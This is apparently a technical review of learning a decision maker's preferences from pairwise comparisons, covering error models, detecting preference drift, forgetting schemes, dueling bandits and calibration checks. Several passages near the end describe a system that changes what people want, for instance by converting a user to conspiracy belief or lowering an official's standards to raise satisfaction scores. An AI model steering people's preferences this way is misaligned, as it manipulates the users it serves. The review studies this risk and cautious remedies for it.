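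Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the real choice probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often the person compared it. The fit is therefore most accurate where most of the search's questions fall, which helps only if the search has found the right region.

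### Comparing error models on held-out answers

More flexible models need more data. At the extreme, a model could have a separate win probability for every pair, which for 20 plans means 190 parameters instead of 20 utilities. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, call that unrealistic for small budgets. For a single official, a reasonable starting point is the probit or logistic formula with a lapse rate fixed at 1% or 2%, so that it doesn't have to be estimated. A "no difference" button adds one parameter, but the official's use of the button provides the data to estimate it. Anchors, random weights and context effects should be added only if they improve predictions of answers that weren't used to fit the model.

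To compare models of human error, the analyst fits each one to most of the answers and scores it on the rest, repeating this until every answer has been held out once. All answers to the same pair should be held out together, so that no model is tested on a question it was fitted to. The score should be the negative log-likelihood rather than accuracy, because models with different error assumptions often predict the same winners. All the models should also be scored on the same held-out questions. De Peuter and colleagues used each model to select its own questions, so the remaining questions differed between models and they had to use a weaker statistical test.

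One person's answers may not be enough to choose between plain probit and a model in which 5% of answers are coin flips. Suppose an official picks the wrong plan on 1% of very easy questions. If the official makes one error in 100 such questions, each with a utility gap of 3, the log-likelihood is 5.2 units higher under the coin-flip model. But there is a 37% chance that the official makes no errors, and then it is 2.5 units higher under plain probit. Pooling answers from several officials helps, even if each has their own utility function, because they may have similar lapse rates.

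The model that predicts choices best doesn't always learn the most accurate utilities, either. In the study of voting districts, participants also ranked six sets of districts. CRCS predicted held-out choices less well than LCL (3,371 against 3,305, where lower is better), but its utilities put about 81% of district pairs in the same order as the participants' rankings, compared with 64% for LCL and 58% for Bradley-Terry. De Peuter and colleagues got these results only after restraining the extra parameters of the flexible models, which could otherwise fit part of the preference as an effect of context. An operator can run the same check by asking the official to rank a few plans separately and keeping those rankings out of the fit.

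## Detecting and handling preferences that change during the search

The assumption of fixed preferences is less safe in a search than in a one-off survey, because the official keeps seeing plans they hadn't known were possible. Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, argues that people often need to see tentative solutions before they know what they can have. They may then add objectives, reweigh the old ones or lower their demands. They may not notice the change, so a system can't rely on them to report it.

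### Four reasons why late answers differ from early ones

An official may learn halfway through a session that one district contains a dialysis clinic, and from then on reject every plan that cuts power there. A change of goal like this is usually sudden. It makes some earlier answers wrong but leaves others valid, because the official's view of cost hasn't changed.

An official who has never had to weigh outages against cost may have no settled view. The first answers are then partly guesses, and the official works out a preference while answering. The later answers are more reliable in this case, but the early ones aren't evidence that the official once wanted the opposite.

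Other changes build up slowly. The official may come to care a little more about fairness with each plan, or may get tired. Fatigue makes the answers noisier without changing the preferences, so the early answers are more reliable, and a system that responds to fatigue by discarding old answers loses its best data.

The system can also cause the change. If it shows the official ten plans in a row with eight-hour outages, a four-hour outage starts to look good. The new preference may be steady, but it depends on which plans the acquisition function happened to pick.

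### How choosing affects later preferences

Psychologists have long suspected that people form some preferences by choosing. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) give the example of a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a shampoo. She remembers buying it before, concludes that she must have had a good reason, and buys it again. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe more than 60 years of research on a related pattern, in which people come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it.

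The standard experiment is the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The two items usually end up further apart, which psychologists call spreading.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) points out that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 officials each rate plans A and B at 7. These ratings are noisy, and half the officials actually like A better by one point while the other half like B better by one point. Each official then chooses a plan, and picks the one they prefer 76% of the time. When they rate the plans again, the chosen plan will lead by 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 points on average, because the choice revealed a difference that the first ratings missed.

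Chen and Risen tested whether choosing changes preferences by having 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th, half of them between the two rankings and half after the second. Spreading, the chosen print's rise in rank plus the rejected print's fall, averaged 2.20 places for students who chose between the rankings and 1.75 for those who chose afterwards, which was not a significant difference. In a second experiment, 100 students were guaranteed the print they picked. Spreading was then 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had some effect, but about half of the spreading appeared without it.

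Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and found the same problem. After a simulated choice between two attractive items, most of the spreading came from a lower rating for the rejected one, a pattern that psychologists had taken as support for their theory.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is false in general, because a model can satisfy all the theorem's assumptions without producing positive spreading. They accept that the paradigm is flawed but think the earlier results, taken as a whole, are still informative. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a reply in which Sagarin and Skowronski showed that the problem shrinks as choices become more random. It also describes "blind choice"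 experiments, in which participants' ratings shifted even though they only believed they were choosing, so their supposed choice couldn't reveal a preference.

The best overall evidence is *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which combined 43 studies (2,191 people) that had corrected for the artefact. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who made a choice scored higher than about 66% of those who didn't.

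The effect doesn't seem to occur everywhere. Alós-Ferrer and Granic gave people choices between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or worse. Chance decided which alternative they saw, and so whether they picked or rejected the target. They then chose between the target and a third lottery, in eight such pairs. On average, the 586 people in the analysis picked the target 6.05 times out of eight if they had picked it before, and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. However, the first choices were obvious and involved no trade-off. Power plans have several conflicting outcomes and no market price, so they seem closer to the items in the meta-analysis, and it is reasonable to expect a modest effect.

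A modest effect could still matter in a search. Each choice makes the chosen plan slightly more attractive to the official, and the acquisition function then proposes more plans like it, which gives the official more chances to choose them. An analyst who looks for the effect can also make the mistake that Chen and Risen identified, because plans the official has just chosen will tend to get higher utilities in the next fit whether or not the official's opinion of them has risen.

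### Why a narrowing search looks like drift

As a search narrows to the good plans, the questions get closer and the official makes more errors, even though neither the preferences nor the noise has changed. With σ = 0.5, the rise is steep:

| Utility gap | Wrong answers | Two answers to the same pair differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 49% |

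As the search narrows to options of similar utility, choices become harder to predict, and a monitor that tracks accuracy will often mistake this for a change in preferences. Campigotto's detector signals a change when the model's accuracy on a new batch of answers is more than 10 percentage points below its previous level. If the utility gap between the options compared shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, the best possible accuracy falls from 92% to 61%. The detector would then cut the weight of all earlier answers by about 31% and restart the search from random options, even though the user's preferences had not changed.

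It's better to compare the number of errors with the number the model predicts. Over 20 questions with a gap of 0.2, a correct model predicts 7.8 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Eight errors would then be unremarkable, while 14 would be a strong sign that something has changed. But this check depends on calibration, because an overconfident model predicts too few errors and will keep raising false alarms.

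### Asking the same pairs early and late

Repeating a fixed set of pairs avoids the problem, because the utility gap between two plans doesn't depend on how far the search has progressed. If the official answers the same pairs differently late in the session, the narrowing of the search can't be the reason.

Asking about each fixed pair twice early in the search and twice late also helps distinguish a change in preference from fatigue. The table shows how often two answers to the same pair differ, assuming a gap of 1.0 and σ = 0.5 at the start.

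| What happened in between | Both early | Both late | One early, one late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Noise doubled | 14% | 36% | 28% |
| Preference reversed | 14% | 14% | 86% |

An official who has changed their mind contradicts old answers but is as consistent as before in recent ones, while a tired official contradicts both. A change that only weakens a preference is harder to distinguish from fatigue, because halving the utility gap between two options has the same effect on choices as doubling the noise. The analyst then has to compare several pairs, since fatigue makes every preference look weaker, while a shift of weight from cost to outages weakens some and strengthens others.

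The most informative pairs for detecting a change in priorities set one outcome against another and get a clear answer at the start. An example is a plan with short outages and a high cost against one with long outages and a low cost. Close pairs are nearly useless because the official's answers to them differ almost half the time even when priorities haven't changed. Pairs in which one plan is better on every outcome are also nearly useless, because no change of priorities would reverse the official's choice.

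Suppose the operator has the official compare ten such pairs once early and once late in the search, and raises an alarm if four or more answers change. With a gap of 1.0, an official whose preferences are stable triggers the alarm less than 5% of the time. If four of the ten preferences have really reversed, the alarm has about a 78% chance of being triggered. If only one has reversed, the chance is about 12%, so this test will usually miss a narrow change of goal.

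Asking the pairs a third time, in the middle of the session, also helps distinguish noise from drift. If the answers vary only because of noise, the last answer should match the first as often as it matches the middle one. If preferences drift gradually, it should match the middle one more often. Chen and Risen used similar reasoning to show that some of the instability in their rankings was noise. The students' first ranking still helped predict their choice once the second ranking was known, which wouldn't have happened if each ranking perfectly recorded a changing preference. That result depended on only four students whose second ranking and choice disagreed.

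Repeating the same pairs probably understates drift, because the official may remember the earlier answer or may like the chosen plan more for having chosen it. Repeated pairs also can't show whether the system caused a change. To test that, the operator needs to randomly assign which plans each of several officials sees in the first half of the session, then ask them all about the same new pairs. If their answers depend on which plans they saw earlier, the display has influenced them.

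### Comparing early and late models

The analyst can also fit one utility model to the first half of the answers and another to the second half. This uses all the data, but the two halves cover different plans. Comparing the models over every possible plan would mostly measure how each one extrapolates to plans it has little data on, so the analyst should compare the models only on plans similar to those in both halves.

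The two models will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed, as the separate session models in the kidney studies did. To find out how much, the analyst can fit a single model to all the answers, use it to simulate new answers to the same questions in the same order, and fit a model to each half of the simulated answers. Repeating the simulation a few hundred times gives the range of differences that noise and narrowing alone produce. An actual difference outside that range suggests that either the preferences or the amount of noise changed.

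A change-point test looks for a sudden change in preferences. It tries every possible moment for the change, fits separate preferences before and after it, and measures how much better the split explains the answers than a single fit does. In the earlier example, an official chose A over B in 30 of 40 comparisons. Fitting a single 75% preference for A gives a log-likelihood of −22.5. If all ten choices of B came at the end, a split after question 30 explains every answer and raises the log-likelihood to 0. If the order were random, the probability of all ten coming last would be about 1 in 850 million.

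Real cases are less extreme, and when the analyst tries 39 possible moments of change, one may produce a convincing split by chance. If all the answers concern one pair, the analyst can shuffle them to see how much a split improves the fit by chance. In an ordinary search, shuffling would mix the easy early questions with the close late ones, so the analyst should simulate answers from the single fitted model instead.

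### Forgetting old answers

If preferences do drift, the simplest remedy is to give old answers less influence. A *sliding window* uses only the latest answers. *Discounting* multiplies the weight of each answer by a factor δ every time a new one arrives. After n answers, the best-fitting utilities are then the ones that minimise

S(f) = −Σₖ δⁿ⁻ᵏ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f

which is the earlier formula with a weight on each answer. With δ = 0.95, the weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The model therefore has an effective sample of about 20 answers, however many questions the official has answered.

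The choice of δ is a tradeoff between responding slowly to changed preferences and having a noisy estimate. The table assumes that the official is repeatedly asked about the same pair, and chooses A 76% of the time before a change of mind and B 76% of the time after it.

| δ | Total weight | Standard error of the estimated 76% | Answers until the model favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 points | 7 |
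| 0.95 | 20 | 7 points | 14 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 4 points | 35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 points | 69 |

The standard errors are smaller than the total weights suggest because many older answers still contribute a little. With δ at 0.95, the estimate varies about as much as a plain average of 39 answers. A sliding window of 39 answers would have the same standard error but would need about 20 answers after the change to favour B. However, after 39 answers the window contains none from before the change, while discounting still gives those older answers 14% of the total weight.

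A delay of 14 answers takes up nearly a quarter of a 60-question session. In a real search the answers are also spread over many plans, so an effective sample of 20 leaves very little information about each. As old answers fade, the estimated utilities of plans that the official rejected early return to the prior, and the search may propose those plans again. Discounting protects against changing preferences, but it loses a lot of useful information if the official's preferences are stable.

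A Gaussian process can represent drift by including time in the kernel. The correlation between the utility of plan x at question t and that of plan x′ at question t′ becomes the usual similarity of the plans multiplied by, for example, 0.95 to the power |t − t′|. The error bars then widen for plans that the official hasn't judged recently. But this kernel assumes that everything drifts, so a plan's utility now would have a correlation of only 0.36 with its utility 20 questions ago.

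For most officials, a better model is probably the sum of a fixed utility function and a drifting one. If the fixed part accounts for 70% of the variance, the correlation between an official's current utilities and those 20 questions later is 0.81, and it never falls below 0.70 over longer gaps. The analyst can estimate the share and speed of the drift by maximising the marginal likelihood, but 60 answers may not be enough to distinguish slow drift from ordinary noise.

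### Forgetting only what has changed

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that real changes in preference are usually partial. A user who used to want short answers from a chatbot and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Dropping old choices with a window, or discounting them, also loses what the system learned about the preference for accuracy, so it has to learn that again.

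One method keeps a matrix that records how much evidence the model has about each combination of features. When a prediction's error exceeds the user's recent average, the method raises the uncertainty again, but only for the combination of features involved in that prediction. In a test with simulated moderate drift on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models, the method scored 4.0 points higher than always picking the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounting. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always picking the predicted best.

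Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated the drift, so these results support selective forgetting if changes are partial but don't show how often real changes are partial. After deployment, their system learns from ratings rather than comparisons. A single rating of 40 where the model expected 85 is informative, so their error tracker can give 70% of its weight to the latest error. A pairwise answer is only right or wrong, and the official in the grid example gives a wrong one about a quarter of the time when comparing neighbouring plans. A tracker for comparisons would therefore respond more slowly, because it would have to average over many more answers.

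### Restarting the search

Discarding old answers isn't enough if the search keeps proposing the same kind of option. Campigotto, with Andrea Passerini and Roberto Battiti, demonstrates this using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and produces new ones by combining and altering the best. A utility model learned from pairwise preferences determines which candidates are best.

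The test problem had two conflicting objectives, and the efficient trade-offs formed several separate clusters. A simulated decision maker gave more and more weight to one objective, switching abruptly between five utility functions over the first 1,200 generations. The best solution sometimes jumped from one cluster to another. Campigotto compared three versions of the method over 500 runs:

- The original method kept all its answers. After the last switch, its solution was more than 35% worse than the best one, because the population was trapped near the earlier optimum.
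- Another version learned only from the latest batch of answers. It recovered completely in the end, but was more than 30% off between generations 900 and 1,200.
- The full method reduced the weight of old answers when accuracy dropped, and also replaced the population with random candidates. With ten solutions to judge in each batch, its error mostly stayed within 10%, apart from a peak at one of the switches.

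The second version had no old answers to bias it, so its slow recovery suggests that fresh candidates matter as much as forgetting old answers. *PREFER* (2026) reports a similar result for personalised summaries of product reviews. When a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another, the estimates lagged. The version that picked review evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, apparently because its early selections constrained later ones less.

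A grid operator can get some of this benefit without a full restart by reserving, say, one question in ten for plans far from the current favourites. If an alarm goes off, the easiest next step is to ask the official. The system could show a fixed pair with both of the official's answers and ask which one stands. "My priorities have changed", "I was unsure before" and "I'm tired" call for different remedies, and without asking, the system would have to guess which one is needed. The answer isn't fully reliable, since the official may not have noticed the change or may invent a reason for a random error. As with any repeated question, the system should ask for reasons only after the last repeat.

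### What the theory of changing preferences guarantees

The dueling bandit is a simplified version of this problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list, learns which one wins, and tries to keep picking good ones. Researchers measure its regret in win probability rather than utility, so the regret is at most 0.5 per round.

When preferences change, regret has to be measured against the best option in each round, which is called *dynamic regret*. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives the example of one option that is best for the first half of the rounds and another that is best for the second half. An algorithm that never switches has low regret against any fixed option, but chooses badly in half the rounds.

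Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove that total dynamic regret need not grow faster than

√(S·K·T)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds and S the number of switches. For gradual change, the corresponding bound is V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V measures the total amount of change.

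With ten plans and two switches, the first formula gives a regret bound of about 447 over 10,000 comparisons, or 0.04 per comparison. Over 60 comparisons the bound is 35, but regret can't exceed 30 anyway. The guarantee is therefore useful for a website with thousands of clicks, but not for one official's session.

*ANACONDA* also requires a Condorcet winner in every round, so it doesn't cover an official whose top plans form a circle. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) drops this requirement by scoring each option on its average chance of beating the others. It also lets each pair affect the person's next state, and so their preferences. This effect multiplies the worst-case regret by the cube root of the number of steps in an episode, which is a factor of 2.7 for 20 steps.

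However, Tsuchiya and colleagues assume that the sequence of preferences across episodes is fixed in advance and can't react to what the algorithm does. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a system that gradually teaches people to expect less. They also measure regret against the best single policy for the whole period, which is a weak standard if the best policy changes halfway.

### Which preferences should count

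Even if the tests show conclusively that the official preferred plan A at the start and prefers plan B now, they can't determine which plan the system should recommend. The later preference is informed by experience with real plans, but it may also reflect tiredness or a skewed selection of plans. The preference the official would hold after careful thought might differ from both.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose actions can change what people want. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any longer period, the best policy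 by this measure is to convert him.

Using only Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them and draw him back if he starts to doubt. Using only his final preferences is worse, because nothing then penalizes the system for changing him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

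Planning only one step ahead prevents some kinds of influence but not all. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust only later. They also point out that people can judge the same numbers in the opposite way when the story behind them changes. If the system were teaching Bob to enjoy something worthwhile, the same initial dislike and later enthusiasm might seem like a success. A formula based only on the ratings therefore cannot distinguish education from manipulation.

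In the grid example, suppose the official's satisfaction with a plan is minus the weighted sum of its outages and cost, and both weights start at 1. Plan G has outages of 1 and a cost of 3, so it scores −4. Plan H has outages of 3 and a cost of 1.5, so it scores −4.5. If seeing a long run of plans with bad outages halves the official's weight on outages, G scores −3.5 and H scores −3. A system judged by the official's satisfaction at the end of the session therefore does better by lowering the official's standards and recommending H (−3) than by leaving them unchanged and recommending G (−4).

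A search that learns only from comparisons can't observe these satisfaction scores, since adding a constant to every utility leaves the choices unchanged. It is therefore not directly rewarded for making the official easier to please. But if a developer tunes the acquisition function on approval ratings, or on how often officials accept the final plan, the tuning can favour sequences of questions that lower people's standards over many sessions, even if nobody intends this.

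People may be able to steer a system that learns from their inconsistent choices. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose considered judgment decides whether to engage with a recommendation, while impulse decides for how long. In this model, users can steer the system by refusing tempting items if they look far enough ahead; otherwise, they end up serving the system's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. A button for "none of these plans is acceptable" would let the official send a similar signal. The model assumes that the user's interests stay fixed within a session, so it addresses conflict between impulse and judgment but not changes in judgment.

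One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to hold. The operator could follow a similarly cautious rule by fitting separate models to the early and late answers and recommending only plans that both rate above the current one. If no plan passes, the official should see the best plan under each model, along with the fixed pairs on which the official's answers changed, and decide which set of priorities to act on.

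## Checking whether the utility estimates are calibrated

An analyst can't observe utilities, so they can only check the choice probabilities that the estimates imply. The check needs answers that were not used to fit the model, because a flexible model can match its training data closely and still predict new answers badly.

### Measures of calibration

Analysts usually plot calibration in a *reliability diagram*. They sort the held-out pairs into bins by the predicted probability that the person chooses the first option, then plot how often people chose it in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. If the points for predictions above 50% lie below the diagonal, the model is overconfident.

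*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |observed share − average prediction|

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, counts each pair in both orders, so a predicted 90% chance that A is chosen also appears as a 10% chance that B is chosen. This keeps the result from depending on which option the analyst lists first. Both entries come from one answer, so they count as one observation in any standard error.

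The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the option won and 0 if it lost. The *log score* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual answer. Lower is better for all three measures.

Many papers report only accuracy and AUC. AUC here is the chance that the model gave the first option a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair where it won than in a randomly chosen pair where it lost.

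Suppose σ is 0.5, and half the test pairs have a utility gap of 0.5 while the other half have a gap of 1.0. The official then picks the better plan 76% of the time in the first half and 92% of the time in the second. The table compares a model that predicts these probabilities correctly, a model that doubles every utility gap (and so predicts 92% and 99.8%), and a model that always predicts 50%.

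| Model | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct utilities | 84% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.413 |
| Utilities doubled | 84% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.143 | 0.575 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Accuracy and AUC depend only on the order of the predictions, so they can't detect the doubling. ECE detects it but gives the useless third model a perfect score, a weakness of binned measures that *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also points out. The Brier and log scores put the models in the right order, but even the correct model doesn't score zero, because the official's answers are noisy. So it makes sense to report ECE together with either the Brier or the log score.

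ECE is also misleading in small samples. With 50 answers spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.10 by chance. With 1,000 answers, the average would be about 0.02.

### What 80% accuracy leaves open

In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) fitted a Gaussian process utility model to a chemist's preferences between candidate drugs. The model described each molecule by its binding strength, lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fat), molecular weight and half-life. They trained it on 80% of 1,200 comparisons and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this 20 times. The average accuracy was 80.4% and the AUC was 0.90.

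These are good results for human judgments, and may be close to the best that the chemist's own consistency allows. But they would be the same whether the model's average predicted chance that the chemist would choose the higher-ranked molecule was 80%, 90% or 97%, as long as the order of the predictions didn't change.

An easy way to add the missing check is to compare the model's accuracy with its average confidence, which is the average probability it gives to its predicted winners. The two should match if the model is calibrated. With 240 test pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the accuracy's standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so an average confidence of 90% would be clear evidence of overconfidence.

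### Fifty pairs predicted at 0.9

Suppose the grid operator's model predicts the winner with a probability of about 0.9 in 50 held-out pairs, and the official answers 38 of them as predicted. The observed share is 0.76, which leaves a gap of 0.14. The standard error of the observed share is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.060

so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 62% to 87%, which excludes 90%. Alternatively, the analyst can ask how often a correct model would do this badly. If the true probability were 0.9, the official would give 38 or fewer of the predicted answers about 0.3% of the time. An analyst who looked at ten bins and picked the worst should multiply that figure by ten, and 3% is much weaker evidence.

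Before looking for a cause in the official's behaviour, the analyst should check how the software computes the probability. The probit formula should include the variance of the estimated gap as well as 2σ², as it does in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which learns which language model a user prefers. A program that omits this variance treats the estimated utilities as exact. With σ at 0.5, it predicts 0.90 for an estimated gap of 0.91. If the variance of the gap is 1.15, the full formula gives 0.76, so this mistake alone could explain the result.

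### Finding the cause

If the formula is right, the model may understate the noise or have the official's preferences wrong. Asking the same 50 pairs again can help show which. If the official picks the predicted plan 76% of the time in every pair, two answers to the same pair will differ 36% of the time, so about 18 of the 50 answers should change. If instead the noise estimate is right, but the official prefers the other plan just as firmly in 17.5% of the pairs, the official will still pick the predicted plan 76% of the time overall, but only about nine answers should change.

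| Cause | Changed answers out of 50 | What should predict held-out answers better |
|---|---|---|
| Noise set too low | About 18 | The same utilities with more noise |
| Wrong shape of utility function | About 9 | A more flexible utility function |
| Drift before the test | About 9 | Less weight on old answers |
| Circular preferences | About 9 | A model without a single utility function |

When the utility has the wrong shape, the wrong predictions also tend to cluster in one kind of plan, such as plans with very long outages. A weighted-sum utility can't represent an official who tolerates two hours without power but not six. The shape mattered in the drug data, where a linear model of the four properties predicted only 61% of the chemist's choices, and adding interactions between the properties raised this to 74%.

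If the official's preferences drift, the errors cluster late in the session, provided that the test questions are spread throughout it. The fixed early and late pairs can then confirm the change. Circular preferences are the least likely explanation, and the analyst should consider them only if several flexible utility functions fail on answers that the official repeats reliably.

These comparisons are fairly easy to make with the models in Benavoli's tutorial. Most of them share the same Gaussian process prior and differ in their likelihood, so the analyst can replace the probit formula with a just-noticeable difference, or with several conflicting utilities, without changing the rest of the model. The analyst should confirm the best-scoring alternative on new answers, because the best of four models on 50 answers may have scored highest by chance.

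### Why the search shouldn't choose the test pairs

Holding out some of the answers that the search has already collected is a weak test of calibration, although it requires no extra questions. The search mostly selects pairs whose winner is hard to predict, so the predictions stay close to 50%. A large calibration error is possible there only if the official has a firm preference that the model doesn't reflect. The 90% bin may be almost empty, so overconfidence in that range would go unnoticed.

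The held-out answers also influenced which questions are in the training data. If the official picks plan F by mistake, the search may then select several more questions about F. Removing the mistaken answer from the fit doesn't remove the questions it led to.

Predicting each answer just before the official gives it avoids this second problem, but the result applies only to the kind of pair that the search selects. Dang and colleagues drew the chemist's questions from the molecules with the highest acquisition scores, so a test on those questions would provide little information about the other molecules in the library.

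The safer method is to draw test pairs at random, by a rule fixed in advance, and mix them in with the search's questions. If the official has time for 60 questions, 15 or 20 of them could be test pairs, and the analyst can add those answers to the final fit once the check is complete. Twenty answers are too few to group by predicted probability, but the analyst can compare the total number of correct predictions with the number expected. If the model assigns an 80% chance to one plan in each of 20 pairs, the official should choose that plan about 16 times. If those probabilities are correct, the official would choose it 12 times or fewer only about 3% of the time.

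In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used a held-out test set in this way to compare five methods of tracking a reward model's uncertainty. Each method learned from up to 60 comparisons, chosen at random or for how much information they were expected to provide. On a simulated walking robot, their own method had the lowest ECE, while an ensemble with comparisons chosen for information had the best Brier score. They measured calibration only on this task, with three runs and simulated answers. When they used answers from many human annotators instead, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to conflicting preferences among the annotators.

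The plans on which the model should be tested also change as the search proposes new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to one version of a chatbot gives inconsistent estimates once training has changed the chatbot's answers. It proposes refitting the model with more weight on comparisons that resemble the new answers. An analyst can weight test pairs similarly, but no weighting helps if the test set contains nothing like the plans that the search now proposes.

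Calibration doesn't always get worse under this pressure. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge scored 25,600 answers from a language model while the model trained on those scores. The judge's probabilities stayed close to the true share of correct answers, and its average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true value throughout training. But the researchers had an answer key and could check every answer, while a grid operator can check only the few pairs the official has time to judge.

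### Calibration among the top-ranked options

If the model badly overestimates the utility of 1% of plans, those plans hardly affect the ECE on random pairs, but a search for the highest estimated utility will find them.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Whether or Where?* for language models that generate several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. With 64 answers, the one kept comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so they recommend measuring how much better the top-scored answers are than the average answer, using data not used to choose the cut-off. In one of their simulations, the chosen answer got worse as the number of candidates grew, although the reward model still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

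These failures were rare in tests of real reward models on tasks with checkable answers. They occurred only in code generation, apart from one that Gui and colleagues produced by hiding the maths question from the reward model. Answers in the top 1% of that model's scores were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average when the question was visible, and 3.1 points less often when it was hidden.

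Correct probabilities for pairs don't guarantee correct probabilities for the overall favourite either. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example that also works for three power plans, A, B and C. Suppose the official's order of preference varies from day to day, with all six orders equally likely. A model gives the orders ABC and CBA a probability of 1/3 each and the other four orders 1/12 each. For every pair, it correctly predicts a 50% chance that the official prefers either plan. But it gives B a 17% chance of being the official's favourite, when the true figure is 33%.

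The same ambiguity affects models of a group. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit several reward functions so that the share of functions that prefer an answer matches the share of people who do. They note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares. For example, two officials who rank three options ABC and CBA split evenly on every pair, and so do two officials who rank them BAC and CAB, but only the second group includes someone whose favourite is B.

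Thies and colleagues also found the problem in fitted models. On survey data about political parties and on film ratings, a method that learned each pairwise probability separately was the best calibrated on pairs, but the model of full rankings they built from its probabilities was poorly calibrated.

The operator can test the top of the ranking by having the official compare randomly chosen plans from the top 5% with a familiar plan of middling quality. Comparisons between top plans are less informative, because most of those predictions will be near 50%. If the model gives the top plan a 90% chance of winning in each of 20 such pairs with the familiar plan, the top plans should win about 18 times. If the predictions were right, they would win 14 times or fewer only about 1% of the time. The operator can also show the official three top plans together and compare the official's favourite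 with the model's prediction. Passing these tests is reassuring only about the plans found so far, because a larger search may find more extreme ones. Even a well-calibrated model also tends to overestimate the plan it ranks highest.

### Simulating answers from the fitted model

A *posterior predictive check* needs no extra questions. The analyst draws a utility function at random from the posterior, simulates the official's answers to the same questions, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real set of answers differs from nearly all the simulated sets in some important way, the model doesn't fit the official's choices in that respect.

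The number of changed answers on repeated pairs is a good feature to compare. If the official changed nine of 20 answers, but the simulations average four and only 1% reach nine, the model probably understates the noise. Other useful features are the number of left-hand choices, errors in the last third of the session, and times the official picks a plan that is worse on every outcome.

These checks are good at suggesting what is wrong with a model, but passing them is weaker evidence than predicting new answers well. The model was fitted to the same answers it is checked against, so its simulations tend to look more realistic than they should.

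### When several models disagree

Another approach is to fit several models from different random starting points, or to different random samples of the answers, and see where their predictions differ. A wide spread of predictions for a pair suggests that there is too little data about it, so it may be worth asking people to compare that pair.

The analyst should compare the utility gaps between plans rather than the utilities themselves, because two models whose utilities differ only by a constant predict the same choices but give every plan a different utility. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by adding a penalty that keeps each model's rewards centred on zero, and warns that other researchers often overlook this step.

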